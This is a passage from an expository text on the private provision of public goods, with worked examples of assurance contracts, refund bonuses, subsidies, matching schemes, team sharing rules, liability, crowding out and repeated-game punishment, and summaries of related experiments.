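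The method also helps with goods that have no natural steps. In the example with diminishing returns, the four members stop at 6 units, although the efficient total is 9. If they collect for one unit at a time, each can pledge 1 towards the seventh, which costs 4, and a member who refuses loses 3.5 and saves only 1. The ninth unit is worth 1.5 to each member, more than the pledge of 1, so the rounds can continue to the efficient total.

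Bagnoli and Lipman showed that their staged game reaches the efficient total however small the steps are, provided that the value of successive units falls and their cost does not. They needed a stricter test of equilibria for this result. If the steps shrink to nothing, the game becomes a repeated version of the usual model of voluntary giving, and the shortfall returns because a member who withholds a little money loses only a little of the good.

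An uncertain cost has a similar effect. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, credit this point to Shmuel Nitzan and Richard Romano, who in 1990 had in mind a firm fighting a court case that would set a precedent for others. More money raises the firm's chance of winning, but no known sum guarantees it. With refunds, a member who pledges x has the expected payoff (35 − x) × F, where F is the probability that the pledges cover the cost. Barbieri and Malueg observe that F can be read as the quantity of an ordinary public good, and 35 − x as the member's remaining private spending.

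When the cost is between 80 and 120 and the collector keeps any excess, each member pledging 23 is an equilibrium. The pledges total 92, which has a 30% chance of covering the cost, so each member's expected payoff is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. If each pledged 27.5, the chance would rise to 75% and the payoff to about 5.6. Members therefore earn more with refunds than the zero they earn without them, but still less than they could. Nitzan and Romano found that with enough uncertainty about the cost, the equilibrium is unique and inefficient.

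### A bonus when the contract fails

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) separates two reasons for not contributing. In his example, a town needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Everyone who helps to finish it gains 900, someone who lets the others build it gains 950, and someone who works on a dike that stays too low loses 100. The possible loss of 100 creates an assurance problem, which refunds solve. The extra 50 from letting others build creates a free-rider problem, which disappears if the mayor announces that work will start only if everybody signs up. Everybody signing is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing. With 25 people there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one. If signing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, doubts about whether the others will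 sign are enough to keep people at home.

Tabarrok's remedy was to pay the signers if the contract fails. An entrepreneur offers each of N people a contract that sets a price S, a required number of signatures K and a bonus F. If at least K people sign, each signer pays S and the entrepreneur provides the good. If fewer sign, nobody pays and each signer receives F.

For the good that costs 100, suppose the entrepreneur requires all four members to sign, charges each 25 and offers a bonus of 2. A member who signs receives 2 if anybody else refuses and 10 if nobody does. A member who refuses gets 0. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, and all four sign. The bonus only has to exceed the trouble of signing, and in equilibrium the entrepreneur never pays it. Tabarrok compares it to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to pay out.

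The dominance depends on every signature being necessary. Suppose the contract needs only three signatures, at a price of 34 each so that three payments cover the cost.

| Other members who sign | Four needed at 25: sign | Four needed at 25: refuse | Three needed at 34: sign | Three needed at 34: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 35 |

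Once three members have signed, the fourth gets the good without paying. In each of the four pure equilibria, three members sign and earn 1 each while the fourth free-rides and earns 35. The group gets the good, so the outcome is efficient, but every member would prefer to be the one who stays out.

If the members have no way to settle who that is, they face a version of the volunteer's dilemma, in which each can only sign with the same probability as the others. With refunds alone, this probability is 8% and the contract succeeds 0.2% of the time, though there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs. With a bonus of 2, the probability is 36% and the contract succeeds 14% of the time. Tabarrok set the random equilibrium aside because the entrepreneur can avoid it by requiring all N signatures.

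Requiring everyone to sign is risky when one person may be stubborn, absent or indifferent to the good. The entrepreneur can avoid this risk if people who did not sign can be excluded, as with a toll bridge. Refusing then earns nothing whatever others do, so signing is a dominant strategy for any required number of signatures. However, an excludable good is not a public good in the textbook sense.

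An entrepreneur without competitors could charge almost 35 and make a profit of nearly 40. Tabarrok expected rivals to drive the price down to 25, because offering a contract costs little. In either case the entrepreneur can profit only if the good is worth more than it costs. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he presents the mechanism as a challenge to Samuelson's conclusion that no decentralised pricing system can provide the best amount of public goods.

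This challenge is much weaker when the entrepreneur doesn't know what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok worked out a case in which valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. The entrepreneur does best to require signatures from half the people, and the contract succeeds half the time. The expected profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok wrote, because his formula also includes the chance that exactly the required number sign, which shrinks as the group grows. The profit is about 2 for 101 people, who value the good at about 50 in total, and about 20 for 10,001 people, who value it at about 5,000. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise concludes that the contracts can rarely raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who certainly value a good above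 some minimum.

### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

In crowdfunding, people choose how much to pledge, so later versions pay a bonus in proportion to the pledge. Suppose each of the four members receives a bonus of 20% of their pledge if the total falls short of 100. No total below 100 can then be an equilibrium, because anyone could pledge a little more and either earn a larger bonus or bring the total to 100.

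The bonus also limits how unequal the pledges can be. A member who pledges x towards a successful total earns 35 − x, but could make the campaign fail by pledging slightly less and collect a bonus of almost 0.2x. Members therefore accept pledges of up to about 29, compared with 35 under refunds alone. With a 40% bonus the limit is 25, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to pledge 25. With a larger bonus, no division of the 100 is an equilibrium, because some member would gain by making the campaign fail. This agrees with the condition in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) that the total bonus must not exceed the net value of the good, which is 40 here.

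Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested these bonuses with students in groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars within two minutes. The students' private valuations ranged from 20 to 100, so a project was worth about 600 to the group on average. Every project was worth more than it cost. Students could see the running total and pledge as often as they liked.

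| If the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and 20% bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them was not significant. The smaller shortfalls fit the theory, which predicts that bonuses eliminate equilibria with low pledges. With refunds alone, 65% of campaigns reached a point at which a single student could have gained by paying the rest, compared with about 90% with bonuses. After that, the students waited to see who would pay, and many campaigns with a bonus on all pledges failed in the last few seconds. Restricting the bonus to the first minute brought the money in earlier and cost less. A third of these worthwhile projects still failed, and success rates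 tended to fall as the students gained experience.

The same three economists tested the bonus in a setting where not everybody has to take part. A developer assembling a site needs several owners to sell, and an owner who holds out can earn more than those who sell. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), by the second half of the laboratory sessions owners made 35% more sales with a bonus than without, and projects reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often.

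Investors may also take a bonus as a sign of a project's quality. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, point out that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it.

Refunds and bonuses matter less if a contribution does some good even when the total falls short. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) added a threshold to the linear game, and reaching it brought a higher return. Almost all groups reached it, and automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly.

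### Agreeing in advance to lose money

A contract can also work by penalising people who give too little. In *Preplay Losing Contracts*, Fligler (2026) proposes that players sign an agreement before the game under which anyone who fails to cooperate gives up some of their own payoff, which nobody else receives. Unlike a group penalty, which falls on the whole team when the total is too low, a losing contract penalises only the person who defected.

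In Fligler's example, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. They agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Confessing alone now means six years instead of one, and confessing when the other does means eleven instead of ten, so both stay silent and neither serves the extra years.

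The same idea works in the linear game, where a player gains 0.6 by keeping a token. If the players agree to forfeit 0.65 for every token kept, pooling everything becomes dominant and each earns 32 instead of 20. It also works for the good that costs between 80 and 120. A member who gives nothing while the others give 30 gains 3.75, so a penalty of 4 for giving less than 30 is enough to make 30 each an equilibrium. Fligler sets the penalty just above the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do. Here that is a little over 30, since giving 30 is wasted if nobody else gives. This penalty makes giving 30 dominant. Fligler also shows that suitable penalties make cooperation a strong equilibrium in an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so no group of players can gain by defecting together.

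The contract needs somebody to enforce it, but nobody in the group gains by collecting the forfeited money, because nobody receives it. Members also have to sign. Fligler suggests that the contract take effect only if everybody signs, and describes signing as strictly dominant. By the usual definition it is only weakly dominant, because a signature changes nothing if somebody else refuses. If two members expect each other to refuse, neither has a reason to sign, which is the weakness that Tabarrok found in plain assurance contracts. Tabarrok's solution, a small payment to those who sign whenever somebody else refuses, would also work here.

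## Subsidies, matching and sharing rules

A losing contract makes members pay for giving too little. A group can also pay members for each unit they give or lower what a unit costs them. Both methods suit goods that grow smoothly, without a threshold. In the running example, members stop at 2 because the next unit is worth 8 to the group but only 2 to its giver. A remedy has to make up the difference of 6.

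### Subsidies equal to the external effect

The most direct remedy is a Pigouvian subsidy, which takes its name from the English economist Arthur Pigou. It pays contributors the marginal external effect of what they give. With a subsidy of 6 per unit, a member's payoff becomes

u(x; y) = 2(x + 3y) − x²/2 + 6x − tax

The slope is 8 − x, so each member's best response is 8 whatever the others give. The subsidies then cost 6 × 32 = 192. If each member pays a fixed tax of 48 towards them, everyone earns 32, as at the social optimum.

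The tax must not depend on the member's own gift. If the group instead adds up the subsidy bill afterwards and splits it four ways, each further unit earns its giver a subsidy of 6 but raises the giver's tax by 1.5, so members stop at 6.5. A subsidy of 8 per unit would correct this, because the giver would keep 8 − 2 = 6.

With diminishing returns, the external effect shrinks as the good grows. In the example where the next unit costs 4 and is worth 10 − G to each of four members, the external effect is 3(10 − G), which is 12 at the equilibrium total of 6 and 3 at the efficient total of 9. The subsidy should equal the external effect at the efficient total, which is 3. It leaves the giver a net cost of 1, so members contribute until 10 − G = 1. A subsidy of 12 would raise the total to 18, although units beyond 10 have negative value to every member.

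### Lindahl prices

In 1919 Erik Lindahl proposed that each person should pay a personal price for a public good. In a Lindahl equilibrium, these prices add up to the good's unit cost, and at those prices everybody asks for the same amount. Ley's survey, *On the private provision of public goods*, uses a two-person diagram to show that such an equilibrium is always efficient.

If members are identical, each pays 1/n of the cost. In the example with diminishing returns, a unit costs 4 and each member pays 1 of that, so each asks for more units until the next is worth only 1 to them, which happens at a total of 9. In the running example, paying a quarter of everyone's costs is the same as pooling them, which led each member to give 8.

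If members value the good differently, each member's price has to depend on how much they value it, which gives them a reason to understate that value.

### Matching each other's gifts

Members can also lower the price of giving for one another by matching each other's gifts. In the model in Guttman's *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), each member first announces a matching rate, the amount they will add for every unit that somebody else gives. Members then choose their flat gifts, and the matches follow automatically. The model predicts efficient provision without coercion if the members are identical and fully informed.

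Suppose all four players match one another's flat gifts one for one. A flat gift of 1 then raises the total by 4, because the other three each add 1. Each player contributes A, the sum of the four flat gifts, and earns 8A − A²/2. All four therefore want A to be 8, which they reach if each makes a flat gift of 2 and adds 6 in matches.

A member cannot gain by refusing to match. If one member announces a rate of zero while the others keep theirs, each unit of her flat gift still raises the total by 4, but each unit from anybody else raises it by only 3. She then makes a flat gift of 8, the others each give only their match of 8, and everybody still earns 32.

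It is also not an equilibrium for nobody to match. If one member offers to add 0.4 for every unit the others give, each of the others raises their gift from 2 to 2.8. The member who matches contributes 3.36 and earns 17.9 instead of 14, and the others earn 19.6. The offers must be binding, because everyone would prefer to collect the others' gifts and then withhold their own matches.

Subsidies between members work similarly. Suppose two people with incomes of 12 each earn a payoff equal to private consumption times total gifts. Without subsidies, each gives 4 and earns 8 × 8 = 64. If each pays half the cost of the other's gifts, total gifts rise to 12 and each earns 6 × 12 = 72. Leif Danziger and Adi Schnytzer showed in 1991 that if people choose these subsidy rates before choosing their gifts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a Lindahl outcome. In such an equilibrium, choices remain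 best responses after any announced rates.

A one-way subsidy can hurt the person who receives it. If the first person pays a third of the second's gifts, the second gives 9 and the first gives nothing beyond the subsidy. The first then earns 9 × 9 = 81, but the second earns 6 × 9 = 54. Ley's survey credits the general result to Robin Boadway, Pierre Pestieau and David Wildasin.

### Rewarding gifts above the average

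Josef Falkinger proposed a scheme that needs no separate tax in *Efficient private provision of public goods when by rewarding deviations from average* (1996). The government rewards members who give more than the others' average and charges those who give less. In the running example the rate is 6 per unit, so a member's payoff is

u(x; y) = 2(x + 3y) − x²/2 + 6(x − y)

The slope is again 8 − x, and each member gives 8. Nobody pays or receives anything when all gifts are equal. If gifts differ, the payments still cancel out, because the differences between each member's gift and the average of the others' gifts add up to zero. The scheme is the same as a subsidy of 8 per unit with the bill split four ways.

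Suppose one member drops to 2 while the other three each give 8. She is 6 below their average and pays 36. Each of the others is 2 above the average of the remaining three and receives 12, which exactly covers the loss her drop caused that member.

| Rule | Payoff of the member who drops to 2 | Payoff of each other member | Left with the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 6, fixed tax of 48 | 14 | 20 | 36 |
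| Falkinger's scheme | 14 | 32 | 0 |
| Equal cost shares | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

To set the rate of 6 here, the government has to know what the good is worth to members. It needs less information if people give money. In the example with diminishing returns, the right rate is 3, which is three quarters of a unit's cost of 4. In general it is (n − 1)/n of the cost, so the government only has to count the members. In the linear game used in laboratory experiments, however, the rate has to exceed 1 − m, so the government must know m.

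If the cost per unit is constant, a subsidy rate of exactly (n − 1)/n makes any division of the efficient total an equilibrium. With a slightly lower rate, experimenters can obtain a single equilibrium close to the optimum.

### Experiments on subsidies and matching

James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested subsidies between players in a Prisoner's Dilemma in 1999. Cooperation rose from one third of players to two thirds when they could first offer to pay each other for cooperating. Guttman tested his own theory in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*. He found that one person's gifts rose with another's. The results supported matching over the standard model, in which each person takes the others' gifts as given.

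Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter found in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* that Falkinger's scheme immediately produced large efficiency gains in many different settings, and that the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well.

Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004), in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, compared Falkinger's scheme with mutual subsidies in the same game. Players in fixed pairs each divided 50 points between a private account and a public one. A player who kept c points earned 5c − c²/20, plus one point for every point in the public account. Without a scheme, each player contributes 10 points in equilibrium, while the efficient contribution is 20. Every pair played 20 rounds without a scheme, then 20 with one.

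| Rule | Predicted total per pair | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 20 | about 36 | about 24 |
| Falkinger's scheme, rate 1/3 | 30 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
| Falkinger's scheme, rate 9/19 | 38 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| Mutual subsidies | 40 | 37.1 | 31.7 |

Under Falkinger's scheme, pairs' totals ended close to the prediction at both rates. At the higher rate, they first overshot the efficient total of 40, which lowers payoffs as a shortfall does. Mutual subsidies raised gifts significantly only in the last five rounds, and the total stayed well below the prediction.

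The participants found mutual subsidies harder to understand, because to choose a subsidy well they had to work out how the other player would respond. Bracht and colleagues also suggest that a weak outside incentive may displace people's own norms of cooperation without providing enough motivation to replace them, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### When the group observes only the total

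Falkinger's scheme requires knowing each member's contribution, but often a group can observe only its total output. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a rule for sharing that output could still lead to efficient effort.

The four members can be treated as a firm in which each unit of effort produces 8 in money and giving x units costs a member x²/2, as before. A sharing rule sets how much each member receives for any total output. Equal shares return 2 per unit to the giver, as in the running example, so each member gives 2 units. To give the efficient 8 units, a member must receive the full 8 that another unit produces, or 1 for every extra 1 of output. The four members would then need 4 in total for every extra 1 of output, but a rule that shares out exactly what the group produces can pay only 1. No smooth rule of this kind can therefore be efficient.

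Rules with jumps fail too, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof. Suppose all four give 8 and one of them cuts back to 7. The cut saves that member 32 − 24.5 = 7.5, so their pay must fall by at least 7.5 to deter it. The group can't tell who cut back, so deterring all four means cutting everybody's pay by at least that much, or 30 in total. But output has fallen by only 8, so total pay must fall by exactly 8.

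A group penalty can make the social optimum an equilibrium. At the optimum, each member gives 8 and the group produces 256, or 64 per member. Suppose each member receives 64 if output reaches 256 and nothing otherwise. If the others each give 8, a member who gives less saves at most 32 but loses 64, so giving 8 each is an equilibrium. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because the rule turns a smooth good into a threshold good.

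The penalty also has to be credible. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that if output falls slightly short, all the members would rather abandon the contract and share the output. They can avoid this by promising the output to an outsider, who will then insist on enforcing the contract.

The outsider can also absorb the difference every day instead of only after a failure. Suppose each member receives the whole value of output, 8 per unit, and pays a fixed fee of 192. Every member then gives 8, because this maximises 8x − x²/2. At the optimum the outsider pays out 4 × 256 = 1,024 and receives 768 in fees and 256 in output, so it breaks even. But if output falls by 8, the outsider pays out 32 less and gains 24 overall. Under either arrangement the outsider profits when the group falls short, which Rasmusen regards as a new problem. Holmstrom concluded that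 firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships, in which the workers divide everything among themselves.

The theorem assumes that members care only about their average pay. Rasmusen showed that members who dislike risk can write an efficient contract without an outsider. If output falls short, one member, picked at random, pays a large penalty to the other three. A shirker has a one in four chance of losing the penalty and a three in four chance of gaining a third of it. This is a fair gamble, so it would not deter somebody indifferent to risk, but a large enough penalty deters somebody who dislikes it. An even riskier contract punishes everyone except one member chosen at random, and Rasmusen proved that it works whenever any contract that shares out the whole output works.

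Holmstrom's problem disappears if the group can observe individual contributions, because it can then charge the person who cut back and pay the others instead of lowering everybody's pay. Falkinger's scheme does this without an outsider. Even a rough measure of contributions can be enough. Rasmusen suggests that risk-neutral members could give the entire output to whoever's measured effort is closest to the efficient level. *How to share it out* (2017) describes another balanced rule, which splits the output unevenly using some statistic of members' efforts.

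More detailed measures of output can also make an efficient sharing rule possible. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, for almost all payoffs, a team of n members has a balanced and efficient rule exactly when the number of separate output measures is greater than the total number of choices the members make divided by n − 1. If each member makes one choice, a team of four therefore needs at least two measures and a team of two needs at least three.

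### Fines, strict liability and negligence

Courts face a similar choice when something fails that several people should have maintained. Varian compared three legal rules for such cases. One is a fine, which goes to the state. Under strict liability, the responsible person pays the victims for their losses, however careful that person was. Under negligence, a person pays only if they took less care than the court's standard required.

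Under the sum rule, the state can get an efficient flood wall built by threatening to fine one member if it fails. The wall is worth 50 to each of four members if it holds, and each unit costs 4. If the fine is 150, the others' combined loss, the named member's stake rises from 50 to 200, so another unit is worth 4(10 − G) to her. She builds until this equals 4, at the efficient total of 9, and the others build nothing. If costs differ, the state should choose the member with the lowest cost.

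Strict liability works equally well here. The named member now pays 50 to each of the others if the wall fails. The others receive 50 whether or not it holds, so they have no reason to build, but the group doesn't need them to. This balanced rule does not contradict Holmstrom's theorem, which applies only if the efficient outcome needs effort from everybody. Varian calls the result delicate, since victims who receive more than they lost may even want the wall to fail.

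Under the weakest-link rule, every member has to maintain their own stretch. Strict liability then fails in this example, because the three compensated members neglect their stretches and the wall has no strength.

A negligence rule keeps every member responsible. Suppose two members have unit costs of 2 and 6. Without liability, they would build the wall to a strength of at most 4, although the efficient strength is 6. If the court sets the standard at 6, the higher-cost member earns 42 − 36 = 6 by meeting it. Without liability, she would earn 32 − 24 = 8 by dropping to 4. With liability, she would also owe 50 whenever the wall failed, which would happen 36% of the time, so her average payoff would be 8 − 18 = −10 and she keeps to the standard.

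Varian notes that the weakest link generally allows other equilibria, and that the legal standard helps by giving everybody the same level to aim at. In this example no lower equilibrium survives, because a careless member would gain by raising their stretch to 6 and escaping liability. He also shows that negligence works when the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's care, but the court must be able to observe each person's care, which Holmstrom's firm cannot do.

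### Public provision and crowding out

A government could instead buy the good itself without changing incentives. Suppose it buys 3 units in the example with diminishing returns and pays for them with a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what people do. The members still stop giving when 10 − G = 4, which happens at a total of 6 units, so private gifts fall from 6 to 3.

| Public units | Private gifts | Total | Payoff each |
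|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 38.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 40.5 |

Economists call this crowding out. Public provision raises the total only once it has displaced all private giving, so the government must supply all 9 units to reach the optimum. In the original running example, public provision does not crowd out private giving, because a member's next unit is worth 2 no matter how much of the good there already is.

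In the income model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, public provision crowds out private giving even when it is funded by a tax that leaves people poorer. The two people with incomes of 12, whose payoff is private consumption times G, each give 4, so G is 8. If the government takes 3 from each and buys 6 units, the tax replaces 3 of each person's gift. Each then gives only 1 and keeps 8 as before, and G is still 8.

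Moving income between givers is neutral for the same reason, as Peter Warr showed in 1983 and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved more generally in 1986. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list complete crowding out by lump-sum taxes on givers among the 1986 paper's surprises. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the assumptions behind these results.

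First, the tax must fall only on givers and take no more from anyone than they were giving. Suppose one person has an income of 24 and four others have 10 each, with the same payoffs as before. The richest gives 12 and the others give nothing. If the government taxes the four non-givers 1 each and buys 4 units, the richest cuts her gift only to 10, so the total rises to 14. Her payoff rises from 144 to 196, and each of the others' from 120 to 126. Giving her the tax money instead would have the same effect, since she would then give 14. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler had shown that a transfer from non-givers to givers can benefit everybody.

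People must also see the link between their taxes and the public good, and the policy must not change the prices of other goods. If those prices change, even redistribution among people who give nothing can affect the total.

Finally, the tax must not change the price of giving. Neslihan Uler showed in 2008 that private provision rises with the tax rate if gifts are tax-deductible. If the state taxes away all income that people do not give and divides the revenue equally, a gift of 1 lowers the giver's own consumption by only 1/n, and provision is efficient. With two people on incomes of 12, total provision is 12, as with mutual subsidies.

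The predictions are hard to reconcile with how people give. Andreoni showed in 1988 that, in theory, only the richest members of a large group contribute. Yet reported charitable donations in the United States are about 2% of GDP, according to Ley's survey. In a laboratory experiment that Andreoni published in 1993, a lump-sum tax only partially crowded out voluntary contributions. One explanation is that people enjoy giving itself, so a tax that funds the same good is not a perfect substitute for their own gift.

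## Repeated play and punishment

Most of the remedies so far need an enforcer, such as a government that pays subsidies or a court that upholds a contract. Members who meet repeatedly can enforce cooperation themselves to some extent by making their later contributions depend on what the others have done.

### Full contribution in the repeated linear game

Suppose the four players of the linear game repeat it with no known end, and all follow a trigger strategy. Each player contributes everything as long as everyone has always done so, and keeps everything forever after a single defection.

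Whether the threat of punishment works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the value now of a token received in the next round, as a fraction of a token received today. It can also reflect the chance that the game stops. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient player has a δ of 0.9.

A player who pools everything earns 32 per round. A defector earns 44 once and 20 in every later round, so defecting gains 12 now and loses 12 in each later round. One token in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ) now. Defecting therefore gives no net gain if 12δ/(1 − δ) is at least 12, which means δ must be at least 0.5.

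With n players and a return of m, withholding a token gains 1 − m now and costs nm − 1 in each later round. Full contribution is an equilibrium if (nm − 1)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − m, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m)

With n = 4 and m = 0.4, the minimum discount factor that sustains contribution is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The threat to stop contributing is credible because everybody keeping their tokens is an equilibrium of each round, so no player gains by contributing while the others keep theirs.

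In theory, cooperation can be easier to sustain in a larger group. If m stays at 0.4, ten players need a δ of only 0.17, since a defector loses the benefit of nine others' contributions. If members instead divide a fixed return of 1.6 per token, the critical δ rises from 0.5 with four players towards 0.625 in very large groups.

### Why so many outcomes are equilibria

The same threat can sustain worse arrangements. Four players who each pool 10 tokens also need a δ of at least 0.5. If three pool everything and the fourth pools nothing, the contributors earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44. A contributor who defects gains 12 once and loses 4 in each later round, so the arrangement is stable if δ is at least 0.75. Two contributors would earn 16 each, less than the 20 they get by keeping their tokens, so no δ can sustain that arrangement.

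Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and Bayer (2019) cites James Friedman's 1971 version of it. If players are patient enough, threats of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than the one-round equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes the social optimum possible but not necessarily likely, because everyone keeping everything in every round is also an equilibrium.

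In the smooth running example, members can gain from repeated play even if they are not patient enough to sustain the optimum. Suppose they return to giving 2 each after a defection. If all give x, a member who drops to 2 gains (x − 2)²/2 now and loses (x − 2)(14 − x)/2 in each later round. A contribution level x above 2 is therefore stable if δ is at least (x − 2)/12. A δ of 0.25 supports contributions of 5, and a δ of 0.5 supports the efficient 8.

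### A known last round

If everyone knows that the linear game ends after ten rounds, selfish players will keep everything in round ten, because no one can punish them afterwards. They will also keep everything in round nine, because nothing they do then will change what happens in round ten. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

This unravelling depends on each round having only one equilibrium. Bayer credits Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna with showing in 1985 that cooperation can survive a known final round if each round has several equilibria, because players can threaten to move to a worse one.

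The footpath with lamps is an example. If the members pay only once, giving 25 each is not an equilibrium, because anyone can gain 5 by giving nothing. Now suppose the path and lamps need funding again next year, which is the final year. The members agree that if everybody gives 25 this year, they will fund the path alone next year, at 15 each, and that otherwise they will give nothing next year. Both plans are equilibria for the final year, and each member earns 15 under the first and 0 under the second. Someone who gives nothing this year gains 5 now but loses 15 next year, so everyone gives 25 and the group has lamps this year.

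### Contributions that others see badly

Trigger strategies assume that every player sees what the others gave. Suppose instead that the players share a signal that reports a defection in 10% of rounds without one and misses 20% of real defections. If the players stop cooperating for good after the first report, the critical δ rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Even players with a δ of 0.9 earn the equivalent of only 26.3 tokens per round instead of 32, because a false report eventually ends cooperation.

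A milder threat works better here. If the players keep their tokens for two rounds after each report and then resume contributing, they still don't gain by defecting when δ is 0.9, and they earn the equivalent of 30.2. Less reliable signals require longer punishments, which increase the loss from each false alarm.

### Contributions that build up a stock

Some contributions change the game that members play next. *All Symmetric Equilibria in Differential Games with Public Goods* (2020) studies this with climate change as its example, in a model where each player responds only to the current stock. The equilibrium in which players respond smoothly to the stock is worse for everyone than any other symmetric equilibrium. Where the model has a steady state that no other outcome would improve on for everyone, trigger-like strategies sustain it, with players reacting differently to a stock that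 is too high than to one that is too low. Players need not remember who did what, because the current stock reflects past behavior.

In Bogatov (2017), *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game*, the stock that players build up is the productivity of the public good. Four players each receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and vote on how many everyone must invest. The average of the two middle votes sets the amount, and players then pool or keep the rest. Each pooled token pays every player m, which starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.01 for each token invested per player. The group does best by investing for three and a half rounds and pooling everything afterwards, which pays each player 169. Bogatov finds that in equilibrium nobody pools until m reaches 1, so players can earn at most 120, by investing for seven rounds and pooling for three. They would earn 100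 by keeping all their tokens.

His calculation leaves out threats. A unanimous vote to invest everything is an equilibrium, even when it wastes the tokens, because no single voter can overturn it. The players could therefore invest for three rounds, pool their tokens for six and keep them in the last, threatening to vote to invest all later endowments if anybody fails to pool. With m at 0.6, a player who withholds 10 tokens gains 4 but loses at least the 10 tokens of the last round. If everyone follows the plan, each player earns 6 × 24 + 10 = 154.

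*Growth and Inequality in Public Good Games* (2014) reports an experiment in which each round's earnings became the next round's endowment. Selfish players who know when the game ends should still give nothing, but contributions rose over time, whereas they usually fall in ordinary games without punishment. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since full pooling with the linear game's numbers would turn 20 tokens into about 2,200 in ten rounds.

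### Punishing the free rider alone

Unlike a trigger strategy, which hurts the contributors along with the defector, a fine can target one person. Suppose that after each round players see one another's contributions and can assign deduction points, each of which costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A player gains 0.6 tokens by withholding one token, and so 12 by withholding all 20. Four deduction points cancel that gain, and five leave the free-rider worse off than if they had contributed.

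The punisher pays for those points, but everybody benefits if the free rider reforms. Punishing is therefore a contribution that each member would rather leave to someone else, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. If four points bring a free rider back to pooling 20 tokens next round, each of the other three gains 8. Any one of them would profit from paying the 4 tokens alone, but would profit more if somebody else did, which is again the volunteer's dilemma. In a last round, or among strangers who will not meet again, punishing brings no return, so selfish players never do it and their threats deter nobody.

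In a game without a known end, players can make further cooperation depend on punishing defectors. Suppose that after any defection the three other players must together assign the defector five punishment points, with nobody assigning more than two, and that cooperation ends for good if one of them doesn't assign their share. Failing to punish saves a player at most 2 tokens and loses them 12 in each later round, so punishing is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/7. Punishment thus lowers the critical δ from 0.5 to about 0.14, provided that players see who punished as well as who contributed.

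Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, mention another solution, by Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, in which rational egoists who can ostracise defectors cooperate in every round of a finite Prisoner's Dilemma except the last. Fehr and Gächter themselves argue that many people punish because they are angry. They asked 33 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how angry they would be with someone who gave 2 when the others gave 14 to 18. The average was 5.7, compared with 3.8 when the others gave only 3 to 7. In a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, even a minority of fair-minded players who can punish can enforce full cooperation among selfish ones.

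Anger does not coordinate people's punishment, and one person's fine may be too small to matter. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) made the effect of punishment depend on how many people joined in. Groups of ten students played ten rounds and could send messages. They passed on what they had learned to the next group through written advice or through members who stayed on. Successive groups became better at punishing together.

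### Ostrom's evidence

Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes communities that managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In the successful ones, users or people answerable to them watched for violations, and penalties started small and grew with repeat offences. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine, so punishing was paid work and the second-order problem did not arise. Ostrom also described commons that had failed, but her cases were not a random sample and the communities differed in many ways besides their penalties, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of punishment.

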